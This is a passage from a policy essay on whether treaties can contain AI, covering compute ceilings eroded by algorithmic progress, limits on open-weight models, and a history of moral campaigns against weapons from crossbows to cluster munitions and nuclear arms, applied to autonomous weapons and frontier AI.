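At the middle rate, the ceiling stops protecting anyone after two years. After three years, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft does not require to be declared could do the training in about six months. Even if inspectors verified that everyone had obeyed the ceiling, the ability it was meant to prevent could still spread.

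Other estimates of g vary widely. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, an older study, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, and estimates that the gain might be 60-fold a year. This is arguably the better measure for a treaty, because the worry is that latecomers will reach a known level, but the estimate rests on a small number of models.

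According to Epoch's data, Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and scored 147 on the Capabilities Index. Six months later, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 with about 1% as much training computation. Epoch calls its Grok estimate speculative, and xAI may have used far more computation than it needed. Still, the January 2025 rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have covered Grok 4 but not Kimi K2.5.

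Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price customers pay to run a model at a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. That fall also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tried to remove both influences and found an efficiency gain of about threefold a year. The 13-fold figure doesn't belong in the formula above, because the formula predicts the size of a training run and the figure measures a price. Falling prices still matter because they determine how many people can afford to use a capability once it exists.

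A ceiling might drift more slowly than the table suggests, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, the transformer was 6 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If much of the recent progress came from scaling up such designs, a ceiling that stopped the scaling would also reduce g. But Ho thinks better training data explains much of the rest, and developers could keep improving their data under any ceiling.

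Negotiators could also lower the ceiling on training compute every year. At Ho's middle rate of algorithmic progress, it would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² FLOP in two years to keep the same margin, and even an undeclared cluster could exceed that within weeks. Inspectors would then have to look for violators in small facilities rather than data centres. The alternative is to slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but the history of encryption suggests that American courts would object.

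### What governments can still hold back

Governments have the best chance of containing AI software before a model exists, because there is little to steal, publish or distil until a training run produces something useful. If a limit on new training bound the leading developers, everyone else would also have less to copy.

Once training ends, the developer can still keep the weights on its own servers. A treaty could forbid companies to publish models above an agreed level of ability, though supporters of open development would object. The treaty would need China's agreement, because Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. In the United States, it would also have to survive Bernstein's argument that code is speech. That argument is weaker for weights, because people read source code to learn from it but don't read weights, which can run to a trillion numbers. A court might still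 treat a ban on publishing weights as a ban on speech.

Governments can also still regulate large-scale use, because it requires data centres, which they can find. The June order shows how fast a government can act when the operator cooperates. Small-scale use is harder to regulate. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

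No government can take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. Yet the US framework for reviewing new models before release leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. The review therefore covers only models that a company could still withdraw.

When a hacking capability is about to become public, the months of lag are useful mainly as time to fix software, and even that time can be wasted. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, after the developers had published the fixes but before users had received them.

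## Have moral campaigns produced weapons treaties that work?

If anyone can download a dangerous model, restraint depends partly on what people would be ashamed to do with it. Campaigners have used shame to limit weapons for centuries. In modern campaigns, they stigmatize a weapon, and a coalition of willing governments writes a treaty banning it. The members then press other countries to follow the treaty even if they haven't joined. More than a hundred countries have given up landmines and cluster munitions this way, though the United States, Russia and China joined neither ban.

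### Crossbows and poison gas

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of Catholic bishops under Pope Innocent II, forbade the "murderous art of crossbowmen and archers". The text in Documenta Catholica Omnia's *Second Lateran Council* covers ordinary bows too, although people usually remember it as a ban on crossbows. It protects only Christians. Violators faced anathema, or exclusion from the Church, so the ban had both moral authority and a penalty.

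Marek, in *Zakaz używania łuku i kuszy w średniowiecznej myśli Kościoła katolickiego o wojnie*, concludes that the Church's ban on bows and crossbows had little effect on medieval armies. Church lawyers held that the ban did not apply in a just war, and most rulers considered their own wars just. Richard I of England made heavy use of crossbowmen and died of a crossbow wound in 1199 while besieging a castle in France.

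The ban on poison gas lasted better, although it began almost by accident. *Norms and Deterrence*, by the political scientists Price and Tannenwald, describes how delegates at The Hague in 1899 outlawed shells that spread asphyxiating gas. No army had such shells yet, and most delegates agreed because they thought the promise was unimportant. The United States refused to join. In the First World War, gas killed about 90,000 people.

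After the First World War, chemical companies and gas-warfare departments in Britain and the United States wanted tariffs and budgets, so they exaggerated what gas could do to cities and frightened people into demanding a ban. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed one through against the unanimous advice of an expert committee. That treaty never took effect, but its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925. According to *The development of the norm against the use of poison* (Moon 2008), the campaign could also draw on an older horror of poison, which soldiers had long associated with treachery.

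The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, and many members reserved the right to retaliate with gas if attacked with it. Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, and Iraq gassed Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, though both were members. Yet the European armies of the Second World War hardly used their huge stocks of gas in battle. Price and Tannenwald connect this difference to the idea that "civilized" nations should not use gas on one another. The stigma therefore protected Europeans much better than Africans, since Italy excused its attacks by saying that Ethiopia did not count as civilized.

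Governments paid little attention to Iraq's attacks at the time, but in 1993 they agreed on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which added inspectors and a ban on possession. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that whether a norm survives violations depends on how violators justify themselves and how others respond. After a gas attack in Syria killed about 1,400 people in August 2013, both sides in the civil war denied responsibility, and the government joined the convention. Some 100,000 deaths from other weapons had prompted no comparable response. The argument is sound but incomplete, because the Syrian government joined under an American threat of force, and its denial did not keep it from using gas again.

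### Blinding lasers

In 1995 the parties to the Geneva convention on conventional weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently. Militaries in about thirty countries had been interested in lasers of some kind, according to *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (Rosert and Sauer, 2020). Sweden and Switzerland began pushing for a ban in 1986, and the Red Cross later supplied medical and legal evidence, without much public shaming. People could easily imagine going blind, even though few had seen a victim of these weapons.

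Supporters of limits on AI often cite the ban on blinding laser weapons because states agreed to it before armies regularly used them. There has been no well-documented case of an army using such a laser in battle since. But the ban required little sacrifice. Armies kept lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs and damaging sensors, and they could still use other weapons against enemy soldiers. The United States, Russia and China all eventually joined. The case is good evidence that states can ban a weapon early, but it is little help in judging what a campaign can achieve when the most powerful states oppose it.

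### Landmines

Landmines were a harder target, because most armies owned them and thought them ordinary. From 1992 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines publicised the injuries of farmers and children who had lost limbs long after the fighting ended. When the Geneva forum produced only modest restrictions, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to sign a complete ban on antipersonnel mines within 14 months. Governments of 122 countries signed it in December 1997. The United States stayed out after the others refused its request for an exception for Korea. Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not sign either.

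Most members of the Mine Ban Treaty have kept their promises. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) counts 162 parties. Of these, 94 have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, and 32 have cleared every minefield they knew of. The stigma against antipersonnel mines probably also influenced the United States, which hardly used them for three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, though it had stopped exporting them before the treaty existed.

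Then Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided they might need mines again and gave notice of withdrawal in the summer of 2025, as Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) records. Under the treaty, a withdrawal takes effect after six months unless the country is at war by then, so a government that expected an invasion had to leave early. Ukraine was already at war and could not lawfully leave. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the treaty does not allow, and it has since made and used antipersonnel mines, some dropped from drones.

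Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of the total that the treaty's members have destroyed. Finland plans to start producing a million mines in 2028.

The casualty figures are weaker evidence of failure. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020, but half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which had joined the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise in Syria largely to civilians returning to mined land.

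There are reports that the United States may have used mines in Iran in March 2026, but according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026), the evidence is of air-dropped antivehicle mines, which the treaty does not cover. The Trump administration had, however, lifted earlier American limits on mines in 2025.

### Cluster munitions and the Oslo Process

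A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs, some of which fail to explode and lie in fields until somebody touches them. Norway began an effort to ban these weapons in November 2006, after the Geneva forum had again failed to agree on a ban. By the first week of December 2008, 94 states had signed a convention, according to ReliefWeb.

Wan and colleagues identify four changes in procedure that set the Oslo Process apart from Geneva.

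| In Geneva | In the Oslo Process | Why it helped |
|---|---|---|
| States can join the talks without wanting a treaty | Participants committed themselves to a shared goal first | Outright opponents mostly stayed away instead of weakening the text |
| One round of talks can lead to another | Two-year deadline | Delay no longer favoured opponents |
| Any state can block a decision | The rules allowed voting | Nobody had a veto |
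| Governments control the talks | Campaigners took part alongside governments | Survivors and experts could dispute military claims directly |

The negotiators adopted the convention in Dublin without a vote. The voting rule still mattered, because a government that threatened to hold out knew the others could outvote it.

The goal was also flexible enough for hesitant governments. Campaigners spoke of the "unacceptable harm" that cluster munitions cause, though some uses could be lawful, as Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster Munitions* points out. Governments could accept that phrase before settling which munitions it covered.

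The journal Disarmament Diplomacy lists the Holy See, the pope's government, in the core group that led these negotiations, along with Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway and Peru. Pope Leo XIV has so far asked states to act on autonomous weapons, but the Holy See could also help bring them together to negotiate, as it did then.

No country has used cluster munitions while a member of the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and members have destroyed nearly 1.5 million of them, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved*. Among non-members, Russia, Ukraine, Myanmar and Syria used them in 2024, and the United States sent them to Ukraine at least seven times between July 2023 and October 2024. Lithuania withdrew from the convention in 2025, the first country to leave any treaty of this kind.

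### The churches and the bomb

Pope John XXIII issued the encyclical *Pacem in terris* in April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He called for a ban on nuclear weapons and for equal, simultaneous cuts in arms under effective mutual control. He was therefore asking for arms-control verification, which Leo XIV does not ask for with AI. Less than four months later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

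Historians mostly credit the test ban to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and public fear of radioactive fallout. They give the pope a smaller role, since the American editor Norman Cousins carried messages between the Vatican, Kennedy and Khrushchev. The treaty left out underground tests because the two superpowers could not agree on inspections, an obstacle that moral pressure had not removed.

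The American Catholic bishops' 1983 letter, *The Challenge of Peace*, produced no treaty. The bishops rejected any first use of nuclear weapons and any deliberate attack on civilians, and accepted nuclear deterrence only as a step toward disarmament. The Reagan administration took the letter seriously enough to lobby its drafters. Historians credit the bishops with making opposition to the arms race respectable among Americans who distrusted peace activists. But new American missiles arrived in Europe that November, and Gorbachev did more than the bishops to bring about the 1987 agreement that removed them.

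The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) followed the landmine campaign's method more closely. Campaigners talked about victims rather than the balance of power, and a majority of UN members adopted it without the nuclear powers. The treaty bans developing, testing, making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and took effect in January 2021, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*. The Holy See ratified it in September 2017, on the first possible day. Two months later Pope Francis condemned even possessing nuclear weapons, which the American bishops had conditionally accepted.

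All nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out of the treaty banning nuclear weapons. They also boycotted its first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026 with 75 countries as parties, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the president of the UN General Assembly expects the number to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). In paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo XIV says the treaty risks remaining "largely symbolic".

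Melissa Parke, who leads the campaign behind the treaty, said the conference had nevertheless influenced the nuclear powers. Britain had just opened an inquiry into its nuclear test veterans, and France had expanded compensation for people harmed by its tests. The timing alone is weak evidence that the conference caused either decision, and neither decision affects any weapons. The parties agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by tests with offers of help. They also urged the nine nuclear states, none of which attended, to keep human control over weapons systems that use AI.

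### Taboo or military value?

Price and Tannenwald argue that taboos changed what leaders thought they could do. A taboo can take effect years before a war, because officers who regard gas as disgraceful do not train with it, which leaves their army unready to use it. A historian might then attribute the lack of gas attacks to the lack of preparation and miss the taboo that caused it.

They make a similar argument about nuclear weapons. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wanted to treat small nuclear weapons like any others, but worried about public opposition to using them in Korea. In 1991 the United States ruled out using nuclear weapons on Iraq, even though Iraq could not have responded in kind. One official reportedly explained, "We just don't do things like that."

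Critics reply that states give up weapons they do not much need. The historian Bret Devereaux makes this case about gas in ACOUP's *Collections* (2020). A mask and suit costing roughly $500 per soldier protect against gas, while no armour a soldier can carry will stop a one-ton bomb. Gas also lingers on ground that a fast-moving army wants to cross. The main users since 1945, Iraq and Syria, had weaker armies that fought from fixed positions or wanted to terrorise civilians. Devereaux also doubts that conscience restrained Stalin from using gas when German troops were near Moscow.

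Deciding between these explanations requires cases in which a condemned weapon would have been useful and the enemy could not have retaliated in kind. Price and Tannenwald cite the fighting on the Pacific islands in the Second World War. The United States did not use gas there, although it would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, and the United States had not ratified the Geneva Protocol. Devereaux's point about fast-moving armies does not explain this, because the defenders were dug in. But the United States was winning, so the case does not show whether it would have used gas if it had been desperate.

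| Ban | Did armies value the weapon? | What happened | Better explained by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bows and crossbows, 1139 | Yes | Armies went on using them | Military value |
| Poison gas, 1925 | They disagreed | Rare between major powers, used on weaker enemies | Both |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Very little | No well-documented battlefield use | Either |
| Landmines, 1997 | Somewhat, and more after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Members destroyed millions; five left | Taboo at first, then military value |
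| Cluster munitions, 2008 | Yes | No use by members, heavy use by some outsiders | Taboo for members, military value for outsiders |
| Nuclear weapons, 2017 | Very highly | No wartime use since 1945, but no owner disarmed under the treaty | Taboo and fear of retaliation for use; military value for possession |

The ban on cluster munitions is the best evidence that a taboo can produce a weapons treaty. Between 2006 and 2008, dozens of governments went from firmly defending these weapons to accepting a complete ban, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*. The weapons had not become less useful in that time. A critic could answer that few of these governments then expected a large war, and Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty supports that view.

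The landmine withdrawals support the critics, except that Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the treaty. Its border is short and far to the north, so mines may matter less there, but Norway had also staked much of its reputation on humanitarian disarmament. Stigma seems able to make governments give up a weapon they find useful, but much less able to make them give up one they think they need to survive.

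### Could a campaign do the same for AI?

The campaigns against mines and cluster munitions targeted recognisable weapons with visible victims and acceptable substitutes. Anyone could recognise a mine in a photograph and understand the harm to a child who had lost a leg without a technical explanation. Armies that gave up antipersonnel mines could still use artillery, antivehicle mines and mines that a soldier sets off by remote control.

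An autonomous weapon can look exactly like a piloted one, so it lacks the first advantage. It may also be hard to tell whom autonomous weapons have harmed. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths, more than 110 of them children. Wan and colleagues cite a Military Times investigation that identified a likely cause as old data, processed by the Maven targeting system, which still listed the school as a military compound. The victims were highly sympathetic, but Maven is not an autonomous weapon. Human planners have also bombed buildings because of old information, and the ruins could not show whether software had played a part.

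For this reason, Rosert and Sauer think the campaign against autonomous weapons has copied the earlier ones too closely. Campaigners began by arguing that machines could not tell civilians from soldiers, which better software might disprove. Rosert and Sauer want them to emphasise human dignity, and to ask states to guarantee human control rather than ban a type of machine. But dignity is abstract, and a violation of it is harder to photograph than a wound. The ban on blinding lasers suggests that campaigners might not need photographs if people can easily imagine the harm, and most people can imagine a machine hunting them.

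Piloted drones are the obvious substitute for autonomous weapons. Jamming can cut a pilot's radio link, which is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy. In Ukraine both sides also fly drones on long fibre-optic cables, which resist jamming and keep a person in control. But a cable limits a drone's range, and one pilot cannot fly a swarm. Piloted drones are good enough for only some missions, so armies will probably resist a complete ban on autonomous weapons more than they resisted the ban on blinding lasers.

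The earlier treaties are a closer precedent for autonomous weapons than this comparison suggests. The mine ban treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines, which are crude autonomous weapons because the victim's footstep sets them off without any decision by a soldier. The cluster munitions convention exempts some more sophisticated munitions that carry fewer than ten bomblets if, among other conditions, each bomblet can detect and attack a single target, such as a tank. The Red Cross's two-tier proposal for autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction.

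Campaigners must also decide how long to stay in Geneva. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* points out that the landmine and cluster munition campaigns each left after one failed review conference, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed through two. It has now been through a third. Wan and colleagues would start an Oslo-style process and accept that the largest powers would not join at first. Rosert and Sauer would rather stay in Geneva and press for majority voting, but the states that use the veto are unlikely to give it up. A treaty negotiated outside Geneva might still make autonomous killing more embarrassing for the powers that refused to join, although, if the experience with mines is a guide, it would have the least effect on countries that feel threatened.

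Frontier AI fits the list much worse. Observers can see a data centre but not whether a dangerous training run is under way inside it. The catastrophe campaigners fear most has no victims yet. Existing models and specialised ones, such as those for medicine, could do some of what a forbidden model would do, but they would not satisfy a government that wanted the most capable general-purpose model because its rival might get one.

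Some of the companies that build frontier AI also warn that it could be catastrophic. This resembles the 1920s, when the gas lobby's exaggerations helped produce a ban that the lobby did not want. One difference is that people in the 1920s had already seen what gas did to soldiers.

A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear ban, with many members but few that possess what it forbids. Unlike the opponents of nuclear weapons, its members might be able to use economic pressure as well as shame. If the Netherlands joined, it could refuse to export the machines that make the most advanced chips, and Japan and South Korea also supply materials or parts that chipmakers need. Using that pressure would mean confronting the United States, on which all three rely for their defence.
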